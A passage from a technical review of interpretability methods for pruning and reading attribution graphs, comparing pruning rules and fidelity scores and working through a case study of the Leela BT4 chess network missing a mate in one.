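Researchers usually prune graphs of language models less severely. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, which often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A pruned Leela graph is much smaller, so the pruning rule can easily determine which reasons for a move appear in it.

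### Keeping the largest effects

Lin and colleagues rank features by how much removing each one changes the move's probability. They keep the top 200 for the case study and the top 100 for statistics over many positions. They then keep only the edges where the earlier feature's effect exceeds 10% of the later feature's activation.

The rule is easy to reproduce, and its ranking comes from the original network's behaviour. However, it keeps 200 features in every position. In a forced recapture, a dozen features might explain the move and the other 188 would be noise. In a complicated middlegame, the 201st feature might matter almost as much as the 200th. A sharp drop in the ranked effects would be a more natural place to cut, but Lin and colleagues don't report how quickly the effects fall off. They present the rule as a safeguard against cherry-picking, and it does stop a researcher from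 choosing nodes by hand, but it doesn't show that 200 features are enough.

### Keeping a share of the influence

The rule of Ameisen and colleagues lets the number of nodes vary and fixes how much of the total influence they must hold. It works on a graph of direct effects:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, so that suppression counts as much as support.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. This gives a matrix A, in which each entry is the share of one node's input that comes from another.
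3. Add up the influence along paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. Here I is the identity matrix, A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and so on. The series ends because no path in the graph loops back on itself.
4. Read each node's influence on the output from the output's row of B. If the graph has several outputs, average their rows, weighted by probability.
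5. Sort the nodes by influence and keep them from the top until they hold about 80% of the total.
6. Recalculate the influences in the smaller graph. Score each edge by its share of its target's input, multiplied by the target's influence, and keep the edges that hold about 98% of the total.

Ameisen and colleagues chose both percentages by hand and call them arbitrary, but the ranking by influence has some experimental support. Across 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than its activation did.

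### A pawn move in five nodes

In this invented graph, White considers the pawn move h3 while a black knight stands on g4. The knight is the only input to two later features. One supports h3 because the pawn would attack the knight, and the other opposes the move because White may need to defend f2 first.

```
knight on g4 ------> pawn can chase knight ---(+4.5)---> logit of h3
      |                                                    ^   ^
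      +------------> f2 under threat ---------(-3.5)-------+   |
king has no escape square --------------------(+2.0)-----------+
```

The logit is 4.5 − 3.5 + 2 = 3. The absolute weights into it add up to 10, so the three features that feed it directly have influences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The knight reaches the logit through the first two, so its influence is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80.

| Feature | Change in logit when removed | Influence | Share of all influence | Running total |
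| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight on g4 | −1.0 | 0.80 | 44% | 44% |
| Pawn can chase knight | −4.5 | 0.45 | 25% | 69% |
| f2 under threat | +3.5 | 0.35 | 19% | 89% |
| King has no escape square | −2.0 | 0.20 | 11% | 100% |

Ranking features by the size of their removal effect puts "pawn can chase knight" and "f2 under threat" first. A reader would see one reason for the move and one against it, but not that both come from the same knight. The 80% rule keeps "knight on g4" and "pawn can chase knight", because the published pseudocode drops the node that would take the running total past the threshold. The resulting graph shows a clear path from the board to the move but omits the reason against h3. A rule that ranked only features that raise the logit would keep "pawn can chase knight" and "king has no escape square" and drop "knight on g4".

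With a threshold of 90%, the influence rule would also keep "f2 under threat". The graph would then show the knight as a reason both for and against h3, rather than only for it.

### Ranking with one backward pass

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, score all features with a single backward pass from the output and keep those above a threshold. They reject the influence matrix because, they say, inverting it is intractable for large feature spaces. That seems too pessimistic for a single output, which needs only one row of B, and a program can compute that row by working backwards through the graph. Computing the edges is the slow part. When Ameisen and colleagues skip some of that work on long prompts, they count the unexplored nodes as errors.

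In the h3 example, a backward pass would score the knight at +1, the two features it activates at +4.5 and −3.5, and the king feature at +2. These scores equal the removal effects with the signs reversed because the example is linear.

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prune during the backward pass instead of after it. Their method blocks the signal at any feature that scores below a threshold, so earlier features get no credit for effects that pass through a discarded node. They compared this method with ordinary attribution on 20 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Across 30 thresholds, their method consistently recovered more of the correct answer's logit with the same number of nodes.

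The method can also produce a graph that overstates the network's preference. Suppose the threshold in the h3 example is 3. Ge and colleagues define the threshold on the signed score, so the method blocks "f2 under threat", which scores −3.5. Only the knight's supporting path remains, so the knight's score rises from 1 to 4.5. The surviving graph then accounts for a logit of 4.5, although the true logit is 3.

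Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, compare several rankings on two small language models. Their own score needs an ordinary prompt and an altered one:

score = Σ_s Δa (W_s · g_s)

Here Δa is the change in the feature's activation between the two prompts, W_s is the direction the feature writes at location s, and g_s is the output's sensitivity to changes there. For BT4, the altered input could be the same board without one pawn. Any feature with the same activation on both boards would score zero, so the choice of altered board would affect the graph, much as the choice of rival move does.

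Chen and colleagues kept the top features under each ranking and measured how far the replacement model's next-word probabilities moved from the original model's. They used KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. These are the averages for Llama-3.2-1B on the task with names:

| Ranking | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient score | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
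| Gradient score with a correction for pairs | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| Effect of altering one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Size of activation | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 |

Ranking features by altering them one at a time works well for the first 50 features, but adding the next 150 barely helps. Chen and colleagues found that most single alterations had no effect because other features compensated. On average, only about 255 features in Llama and 185 in Gemma-2-2B had any effect when altered alone, so the ranking was no better than random beyond roughly 200 features.

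This may also be a problem for the Leela graphs, which rank features by single removals and keep only the top 200. The result doesn't transfer directly, because BT4 is a different network and Lin and colleagues intervene on the original instead of a replacement model. But the lower part of their top 200 could be close to arbitrary. One could check this by repeating the ranking with a slightly different steering factor and counting how many features change places.

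All the gradient rankings did far better than chance. It took about 4,000 randomly chosen active features to match the fidelity of the best 100, which suggests that much of the relevant computation is concentrated in a few features. The best 200 still restored only 43% of the preference for the right name over the wrong one in Llama and 55% in Gemma.

### Backups

Removing features one at a time is most misleading when the features are redundant. If a move's logit falls from 3.0 to 2.9 when either of two features is removed, but to 0 when both are, then a cutoff that keeps only features whose removal lowers the logit by at least 0.5 discards both. The graph then loses the main reason for the move. BT4's three similar bishop features are redundant in this way.

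A researcher can detect the problem by removing all the discarded features in one run. If the move's logit drops sharply, the graph has lost something important. To find what was lost, the researcher can group features that have similar decoder directions and are active on the same squares, then remove each group together. Testing every pair isn't practical, since 57,600 features form about 1.7 billion pairs.

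Chen and colleagues test only features just below the cutoff, pairing each with eight features sampled from the safely selected core. They measure a pair's synergy as what the two features recover together minus what each recovers alone. In Llama, a feature for words beginning with J had a synergy of +0.156 with a later feature for given names. Its synergy with a feature for the name "Jacob" was −0.375, a sign that the two carry overlapping information. The correction raises the scores of features with positive synergy and leaves those of redundant features unchanged. On the name task, 50 features selected with the correction matched the fidelity of 75 selected without it, but the advantage disappeared at 200 features.

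A graph of direct contributions handles redundancy better because it divides up the input that a later feature received. If two bishop features each supplied half of that input, each would get half the credit. The graph still can't show a backup that becomes active only after another component is removed.

Redundancy across layers can also break a path. Separate substitutes can produce a chain of nearly identical features, as they may in BT4. If pruning removes one of these features, or a poor substitute misses it, the path loses its connection to the input.

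### Contributions that cancel

Suppose three features contribute +3, −3 and +1 to a logit. The first two cancel, leaving a net logit of +1 that comes from the third. A rule that keeps the two largest effects keeps the cancelling pair and drops the +1. The influence rule is no better in such a small graph. It gives the features 43%, 43% and 14% of the influence, so an 80% threshold keeps only one of the cancelling pair, and which one depends on how the tie is ordered. The pruned graph then shows either +3 or −3 with nothing to offset it.

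A single feature's effects along two different paths can also cancel. The effects of the knight-on-g4 feature nearly do, so it ranks last by removal effect but first by influence. A large gap between a feature's two rankings is therefore a useful sign of cancellation.

Another sign is a large difference between the absolute and signed sums of a node's inputs, which are 7 and 1 in this example. When the sums differ this much, the graph should keep the largest contributions of each sign and show both sums next to the node. Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant of their method that sets negative weights to zero. This would make the problem worse, because features that only suppress others would have no influence.

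### Many weak features

In the g2 position, the logits of BT4's top two moves, fxg7+ and Qxh7+, differ by only 0.22. The 57,400 features left out of a 200-feature graph could produce that whole difference if they all shifted it in the same direction by an average of 0.000004, an effect too small to notice in a ranked list.

The effects probably don't all have the same sign, since about as many features raise a move's probability as lower it. If each discarded feature had an effect of 0.0001 with a random sign, their total would typically be about 0.02, compared with 5.7 if all the signs were the same. But the signs may not be random, since a dozen features for a sound pawn structure could all raise the probability of the same quiet move.

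If pruning has cut many weak features, ablating the remaining nodes together will account for only part of the logit, and the ranked list will have a long, flat tail. Lowering the cutoff makes the graph unreadable long before it captures the tail, so it is probably better to combine weak features of the same kind, such as all those that detect the player's own pawns, into one node.

The same problem affects edges. If twenty earlier features each account for 5% of a later feature's activation, the 10% rule deletes all twenty edges, and the later feature appears in the graph with no visible cause.

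### Features that support every move

A feature that raises the logits of two moves equally can rank highly in a graph of either logit, but it does not appear in a graph of the difference between them.

Dropping a feature that contributes about equally to both moves' logits is correct if the question is why the network prefers one move to the other. But the network may still use it to estimate value or to choose between other moves. A researcher can find such features by comparing the graphs of the separate logits with the graph of their difference, and can list them beside the main graph as shared background.

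Ameisen and colleagues deliberately omit features that only detect a maths problem from their simplified diagrams of addition, even though the model depends on them. They suggest comparing a family of prompts and setting aside any feature that is active in all of them. For chess, researchers could compare positions with the same tactical theme, but this could also remove the feature for the theme itself.

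### Error nodes

Pruning error nodes removes parts of the graph that nobody can interpret, but it also hides how much of the output the features fail to explain. Ge and colleagues remove all error nodes before they look for important features, though they acknowledge that these nodes help the model perform well. Suppose features contribute 1.5 to a logit of 4 and error nodes contribute the other 2.5. Without the error nodes, the graph looks complete but explains less than half of the logit.

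In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a prompt disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. The substitutes' training data probably included little text of this kind. Substitutes trained on ordinary human chess games could have the same problem with bizarre positions.

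To detect hidden errors, a researcher can check whether the visible edges into a node add up to its activation. *CodeCircuit* also includes a ratio for the whole graph, the total absolute weight of edges from error nodes divided by the total from features. In the example above, it is 2.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.7. The ratio is crude because an edge to an unimportant feature counts as much as an edge to the output.

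In a direct-effect graph for BT4, a researcher could merge the 1,920 error nodes into 30, one for each module, and label each with its share of influence.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, each ranging from 0 to 1, to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features rather than errors.

The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input without passing through an error node. The **completeness score** is the fraction of a node's direct input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. To score a pruned graph, researchers count the pruned nodes as errors.

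In the h3 example, suppose "knight on g4" and "king has no escape square" are inputs read directly from the board. Before pruning, the replacement and completeness scores are both 1. The 80% rule leaves only the path from the knight through "pawn can chase knight", which carries 0.45 of the logit's influence, so the replacement score falls to 0.45. The logit has a weight of 1 and 45% of its input explained, while "pawn can chase knight" has a weight of 0.45 and all of its input explained. The completeness score is (0.45 + 0.45) ÷ 1.45, or 0.62.

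The graph that keeps the two features with the largest removal effects has a replacement score of 0, because neither feature's path reaches the board, and a completeness score of 0.44. The scores measure only how much influence can be traced through a graph, so the graph that omits the evidence against the move scores higher.

The replacement score is usually lower than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If features supply 90% of every node's input, completeness is 0.90 for paths of any length, but replacement is 0.73 for paths of three steps and 0.35 for paths of ten. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. On the same prompt, per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 on completeness but only 0.37 on replacement. Since BT4's features come from 30 separate substitutes,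 its graphs would probably also score much lower on replacement than on completeness.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used both scores to compare four designs of cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer language model. The proposed design keeps the 360 strongest features for each token across all layers combined, whereas the usual Top-K design keeps exactly 10 in every layer. BatchTopK chooses features across a whole batch during training and uses fixed thresholds afterwards. Each design's scores are averages over the same 100 prompts.

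| Design | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Top-K within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Top-K across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Choosing features across layers raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008. Both gains are modest, and Zhuo and colleagues give no margins of error. The design could still suit BT4, because its substitutes allow 30 features per square in every module even though attention in the middle layers is the hardest part to reproduce.

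JumpReLU had the second-highest replacement score even though it had the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths around error nodes. A larger graph can therefore score higher without being better, so comparisons should hold the number of active features constant or at least report it.

A feature that nobody can interpret also counts as fully explained in these scores. The scores don't measure whether the substitutes compute their outputs the same way as the original network, and they don't explain the frozen attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues don't calculate the scores for their simplified diagrams, which are smaller than the pruned graphs behind them, so a pruned graph's high score may not apply to the diagram readers see.

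Lin and colleagues report neither score. The scores' definitions don't fit their graphs, which use total effects that overlap and don't add up to a node's activation. To compute them, a researcher would first need to build direct-effect graphs with error nodes for BT4.

### Trying several thresholds

No single cutoff is clearly right, so it is best to report results for several. Ameisen and colleagues show what happens to one graph, for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym, as the threshold for nodes changes:

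| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 80% to 90% adds 82 nodes and raises completeness by 0.13. The next 99 nodes raise it by only 0.04. For this prompt, 90% looks like a better compromise than the default if the reader can manage 137 nodes.

A researcher should also check which named features and paths survive at each threshold, and whether any new feature opposes the move, because the scores alone don't show whether the explanation has changed. In the h3 example, the path from the knight to the pawn move appears at both 80% and 90%, but only the larger graph shows that the knight is also a reason not to make that move.

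Chen and colleagues tested budgets from 50 to 800 features, and Ge and colleagues tested 30 thresholds, but both studied language models. Among the policy studies, Lin and colleagues varied the steering factor but not the number of features or the 10% cutoff for edges. The CoinRun and Decision Transformer studies had no feature graph to prune. Trying other numbers of features on BT4 would take little extra computation, because Lin and colleagues' method already removes every active feature to rank them. They could cut the same list at 50, 100, 200 and 400 features and report whether the explanation of Qxh7+ stays the same.

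## Reading a graph: a chess position worked through

After pruning, each node in a Leela graph is still labeled only with a code. For example, Lorsa.7.14502@h7 means attention feature 14502 in layer 7 (BT4's layers run from 0 to 14), active on square h7. To read the graph, an analyst has to work out what each feature represents, group related features, and test the resulting explanation by altering the network.

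### From a number to a name

The usual first step in interpreting a feature is to look at the inputs on which it is most active. Lin and colleagues built an interface that shows these boards with the active squares in red. For attention features, it also shows the z-pattern by drawing arrows between each active square and the square that contributed most to it. Feature 14502 is active on squares that the player to move can reach with a bishop, and its z-pattern links those squares to the bishop, so the researchers labelled it "own bishop movement".

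A feature's name can fit the first examples and still be wrong. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a feature in the language model Gemma-2-2B that is active on "is" in the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and looks like a detector for that word. When they tried five related prompts, the feature was also active on "the" and "as", and its strongest activation by far was on a "the" just before "capital". They concluded that the feature leads the model to say "capital".

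The same check would be easy in chess. If the feature on h7 represents the reach of a bishop on d3, it should stay active when the bishop moves to c2, which is on the same diagonal, and switch off when the bishop moves to d2. Placing a pawn on f5 would distinguish a feature for the bishop's reach from one for a bishop on the same diagonal as h7, because the pawn blocks the bishop's path but leaves it on that diagonal.

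Lin and colleagues instead wrote a rule for each feature name and tested it on up to 1,000 sampled activations per feature, ignoring any activation below 10% of the feature's maximum. The table gives the precision (the share of active squares that fit the rule) and recall (the share of fitting squares that are active) for five of these rules.

| Name | Module and layer | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
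| Opponent's knight | MLP, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Target square of the preferred move | MLP, 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Source square of the preferred move | MLP, 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate | MLP, 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square of the same colour as own king | Attention, 7 | 100% | 8.6% |

The knight feature is the simplest case, because the name and the feature pick out exactly the same squares.

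The source-square feature is harder to interpret. Its precision is 88%, far above the 1.6% expected for a random square, since each position has one preferred move and so one source square. But the feature is inactive on 98.3% of source squares, so its name describes most of its activations without explaining when they occur. The feature may respond to a particular kind of move that the rule doesn't specify.

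A third of the squares where the mate-threat feature is active don't fit the rule, and it is inactive on nine out of ten squares that do. Mate threats are rare, so the feature's 67% precision still makes it useful evidence of one. Lin and colleagues point out that their test counts a weak activation on an irrelevant square as a full error, which makes tactical features look noisier than they are.

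If a feature has high precision, its presence in the graph is good evidence that the named fact holds on that square. But its absence is almost no evidence that the fact is false if the feature has low recall.

### Writing rules automatically

Lin and colleagues publish rules for 21 features that they chose from about 490,000. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested features much more systematically in a small network for 6×6 Othello. The network learned to predict legal moves in random games, so it is not a policy trained to win. For each feature with enough examples, a program fitted a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) using about 700 facts about the board and recent moves. According to one tree, a feature in layer 2 is active when all four corners are occupied and three of the edges are full.

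Zhang scored the trees by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The share of transcoder features that had a tree with an F1 above 0.99 fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the sixth and last. Replacing the single trees with random forests, which combine many trees, showed that the simple form of the rules was not the main obstacle. For 13 to 20% of features, the list of 700 facts lacked the concept the feature represented.

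The scores may be somewhat inflated because Zhang sampled active and inactive cases in equal numbers. Suppose a rule correctly flags 99% of the active cases and wrongly flags 1% of the inactive ones. Its precision is 99% in a balanced sample, but if the feature is active in only 1% of real cases, half of the rule's positive predictions will be wrong.

By the same standard, only three of the 21 published Leela features have an F1 above 0.99, and all three are in layer 0. The mate-threat feature scores 0.17. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a similar decline with depth in another strong chess transformer (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*). They could detect human concepts such as knight outposts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. The features closest to the move, which a reader most wants to understand, are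 therefore likely to be the hardest to name.

### What the players' ratings measure

The human scores measure something less strictly defined than the rules do. The three players, with chess ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored each unit for consistency and complexity.

| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoder feature | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa feature | 3.73 | 2.54 |
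| MLP neuron | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The players saw Lorsa features without their z-patterns so that the three kinds of unit would look alike. Hiding the z-patterns probably lowered the Lorsa score, since they often make a feature's meaning obvious. For example, a feature for a knight's reach is much easier to recognise with arrows leading back to the knight.

A high consistency score means that a player saw a common pattern in the boards. The three players might still have named the feature differently, and later layers might not use it in the way its name suggests. Lin and colleagues don't report how many features the players scored or how closely they agreed, so it is hard to know how reliable the gap between 4.15 and 3.73 is.

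### One concept, several features

Lin and colleagues attribute much of the low recall to feature splitting, in which the sparse model divides a broad concept among several narrower features. If every source-square feature covered a different 1.7% of source squares, it would take about 59 features to cover them all. A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases. For example, a general feature for a bishop's reach might be inactive on h7 because a narrower feature for bishops attacking the pawns around a king is active there.

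Splitting is a plausible explanation, but it needs a test, which Lin and colleagues don't report. If it is correct, researchers should be able to find the other source-square features and show that together they cover most source squares. If those features don't exist, the original name was probably wrong.

Conversely, several features can follow almost the same rule. The Othello feature for a nearly full board had 29 duplicates. Zhang suggests that training gives more capacity to conspicuous patterns.

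### Grouping features into supernodes

Splitting and duplication make a graph look more complicated than the computation it describes, so analysts combine related features into supernodes. In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew for a model completing the acronym "DAG", each box is a supernode. Features for the word "Digital" lead to features for saying D in the right position, which lead to features for saying "DAG". Lin and colleagues group their features the same way before displaying a pathway.

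Grouping features into a supernode is a matter of judgement, and it can hide differences between them. Two king-safety features may have opposite effects on a move, and a single supernode will show neither effect clearly. A supernode therefore needs a test separate from those of its members.

Birardi and Paulo ran such a test with a program that uses explicit rules to group features by their activations on related prompts. For the Dallas prompt, the program placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, while a human annotator had placed 21 features into five. The researchers then took prompts about the other 49 US states, suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for Texas. If the groups were correct, the model should name Austin as the capital.

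The model switched to Austin in 40 of the 49 cases with the program's groups and in 38 with the human annotator's groups for Texas. It never switched with randomly chosen features, and it switched in at most 6 cases with features chosen only for their influence. Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and several strengths for each case, and counted a success if any of them worked. They allowed a similar range of attempts for the controls, so the comparison is fair, but the success rates are best cases. On a task about painters, the method changed the answer in only 18.9% of cases.

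According to Birardi and Paulo, an experienced analyst needs about two hours to read one graph by hand, so automatic naming would save a lot of work. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model grouped features using only their written descriptions. Its groups were as interpretable as human ones on automated measures, and it found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals.

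Lin and colleagues found that language models could not reliably interpret chess features, even when given the board, the active squares and the main source squares. People find many of these features easier to interpret within a pathway than alone. However, an analyst who names features to fit their neighbours will tend to produce a sensible-looking pathway even if the names are wrong.

### The position

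Lin and colleagues' main case study is the position from earlier sections in which BT4 misses a mate in one. White has a queen on h3, a bishop on d3 and pawns on f6 and g2. Black has a king on h8, a rook on f7, a knight on g7 and a pawn on h7, and the candidate moves imply that Black's queen is on d7. The other pieces on the board do not matter for the three findings.

Qxh7+ is mate. The king can't take the queen because the bishop protects h7, and the queen covers the king's escape square on g8. The knight on g7 blocks Black's rook from defending h7. But BT4 gives Qxh7+ only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for fxg7+, which captures the knight with check, and 26.1% for Qxd7, which captures Black's queen.

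BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, so this failure is unusual. The position illustrates well how a graph can help diagnose a mistake, but it may not show how BT4 usually chooses moves.

### Finding 1: the bishop's control of h7

The graph for Qxh7+ contains three attention features that are active on h7 and receive their input largely from d3. They are in layers 1, 7 and 8, and all seem to represent squares that the player's bishop can reach. The features in layers 7 and 8 have precisions of 86.3% and 98.7%. The published list of rules doesn't include the layer 1 feature, so its name is based on its strongest examples and its similarity to the other two.

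To test this reading, Lin and colleagues zeroed the attention from h7 to d3 in all three features. The activations on h7 fell sharply, but the probability of Qxh7+ fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%.

The drop is small, considering that the mate depends on the bishop protecting h7. If the network had lost all information about that protection, Qxh7+ should look like a blunder that gives up the queen for a pawn. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop's small size to backup features in other layers, which they call cross-layer superposition.

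Steering the three features with a factor of −2 lowered the probability to 0.7%. This factor replaces each feature's contribution to the residual stream with its negative, whereas a factor of −1 would only remove the contribution.

A reversed feature can cancel others that write in the same direction. Suppose five similar features each contribute 1 unit to a later feature. Removing three leaves 2 units, which may be enough to keep the later feature active, but reversing those three leaves −1. We would expect the drop to 0.7% if BT4 had backup features like these.

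In log-odds, the reversal had about 14 times the effect of the masking, but it doesn't show how many backups there are, or how the network would behave without any information about the bishop. In the same example, reversing three of ten features would leave 4 units, and reversing three of four would leave −2. The later layers may also never have encountered a large negative amount in training, so part of the drop could come from disruption. A cleaner experiment would find all the features that represent the bishop's control of h7 and set them to zero together.

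The three features' decoder directions are similar (0.82 to 0.97), so later layers can respond to their signals in much the same way. This supports the idea that the features back one another up. If the directions were not similar, reversing one feature would not cancel the others.

The random baseline of 0.17 calls for some caution, because unrelated directions in a 1,024-dimensional space should have an average similarity close to zero. The vectors probably share a component that has nothing to do with bishops. Still, 0.82 is far above the baseline, and the z-patterns provide separate evidence that the features have similar roles. Together, the results make a good case that BT4 uses attention more than once to move information about the bishop from d3 to h7.

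### Finding 2: the rook that doesn't defend h7

An attention feature in layer 0 represents squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank. In this position it is active on g7, next to the rook on f7, but not on h7, which is behind the knight. (Its published rule refers to a knight where its name refers to a rook. This is almost certainly a slip, since knights don't move along ranks.)

Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there. The probability of Qxh7+ fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. They also recorded how six later features on h7 changed:

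| Feature on h7 | Module and layer | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enemy knight blocks the rook's protection | Attention, 1 | −100% |
| Queen check near the king, supported along a diagonal | Attention, 1 | −100% |
| Attack and defence around the pawns in front of the king | Attention, 1 | −100% |
| Target of the queen | MLP, 8 | −100% |
| Pawn capture that gives check | MLP, 13 | −14.8% |
| Square where own queen gives mate | MLP, 13 | −31.5% |

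The changes make sense in chess terms. If the rook protects h7, the knight is not blocking it, so the first feature should disappear. A queen on h7 would also no longer be safe, so the features for a supported attack should weaken.

But the feature for mate on h7 keeps more than two thirds of its activation, even though there would be no mate if h7 were defended. The feature's name may be too specific. The published rule tests only whether a queen or rook can give check on the square, which would still be true if the rook defended it, and even that rule has a precision of only 64.5%. Or the copied signal may have had only a partial effect on the later layers, because every other feature still represented a board with a knight between the rook and the pawn.

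The experiment shows that adding a signal for rook coverage is enough to make BT4 avoid the move. It provides weaker evidence that the network relied on the absence of this signal in the original position. The feature has a recall of 23.8%, so it is inactive on most squares that a rook covers, and the network probably has other ways to represent that a rook covers a square.

Lin and colleagues don't report copying an unrelated feature of similar strength onto h7. That control would show how much any foreign signal on that square disturbs the move. Moving the knight off g7 would also help, by showing whether the same features disappear when the rook actually defends the pawn.

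### Finding 3: the pawn on g2

White's pawn on g2 takes no part in the mate, but removing the feature that marks the pawn raises the probability of Qxh7+ to 90.6%. Removing the pawn itself raises the probability to 91.7%.

Lin and colleagues explain the result through two later features. The queen-exchange feature on h3, which weakened by 37%, tends to be more active when the player's queen is protected, so they infer that BT4 now represents the queen as unprotected and is more likely to move it. The other feature, which represents checks by an enemy rook or queen, moved from g2 to g7. They interpret this as a sign that BT4 now represents g7 as vulnerable and is less likely to move the f6 pawn that guards it. They conclude that the pawn on g2 makes the network overvalue its secure defence and miss the win, a state they call "defensive fixation".

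A simpler explanation is that removing the g2 pawn makes fxg7+ a much worse move. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, which Black's queen attacks from d7, and it shields White's king on the g-file. Without it, Black could probably answer fxg7+ by recapturing with the rook, which would give check along the open file and leave White's queen under attack. Even a network with no bias towards defence should give fxg7+ a lower probability on that board. Consistent with this, the split of the log-odds showed that most of the shift towards the mate came from the fall in the probability of fxg7+.

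On this reading, the close match between removing the feature and removing the pawn doesn't show that BT4 gives the pawn too much importance.

To support the researchers' explanation, the two intermediate features would have to carry a large part of the effect. Lin and colleagues tested each of them separately:

| Intervention | Move | Change in probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the g2-pawn feature | Qxh7+ | +61.8 points |
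| Reverse the queen-exchange feature on h3 | Qxh7+ | +3.62 points |
| Remove the g2-pawn feature | fxg7+ | −34.6 points |
| Copy the rook-check feature from g2 to g7 | fxg7+ | −3.20 points |

The second row overstates the contribution of the queen-exchange feature because Lin and colleagues used a factor of −2, more than five times the 37% reduction that removing the pawn feature caused. If the response is roughly linear, a 37% reduction would raise Qxh7+ by about 0.7 points, or 1% of the total effect. The rook-check feature accounts for about 9% of the fall in fxg7+ when measured in probability and about 4% when measured in log-odds.

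The name of the queen-exchange feature is also uncertain. Its activation correlates at 0.52 with whether the queen is protected, so protection accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. The published rules test another queen-exchange feature in layer 5, but not this one in layer 10.

The third candidate move, Qxd7, also counts against this explanation. If BT4 were moving the queen because it was unprotected, Qxd7 should have become more likely too, since it moves the queen and captures its attacker. Instead, its probability fell from 26.1% to 0.28%.

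The small effects don't rule out this explanation. The network may represent the queen's protection with many features, as it does the bishop's control of h7, so changing one might have little effect. Copying the rook-check feature to g7 while the pawn was still on g2 also gave the network contradictory information, which could have weakened the response. But most of the pawn's effect on the move is still untraced, and the different-position explanation fits the evidence better and requires fewer assumptions.

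BT4 has still made a mistake, because Qxh7+ wins at once with or without the g2 pawn. Defensive details shouldn't affect the choice when mate is available. However, we can't tell from a single position whether the network gives too much weight to defence or too little to the mate, since either error would produce the same difference between the logits.

### Evidence for a cautious bias

Another study better supports the idea that Leela networks are too cautious. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined the older Leela network that Jenner and colleagues used. They read out a provisional move after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and applying the policy head. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in mate, and in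 68.3% of them the network chose a quiet move instead.

The researchers then looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls how much weight the network gives to reducing the opponent's threats. Steering against this direction at layer 13 recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved without steering. Steering with random directions helped much less.

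Sandmann and colleagues suggest that Leela learned a general preference for safe moves, which is useful in most games but wrong in these puzzles. The training objective doesn't seem to explain this caution. When they ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the network would have learned to prefer these solutions if it had trained on the positions.

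This makes a cautious bias in BT4 more plausible, but it isn't strong evidence about the g2 position, because fxg7+ captures a piece with check and the moves that replaced the solution were usually quiet. Sandmann and colleagues found that other Leela networks also forget solutions, but they tested the cause in only one network. Reading out BT4's provisional move after each layer in the g2 position would be a direct check. If Qxh7+ led until the last few layers, something in those layers would be overriding a mate the network had already found. The problem would lie in earlier layers if Qxh7+ never led.

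### Attack and defence in other positions

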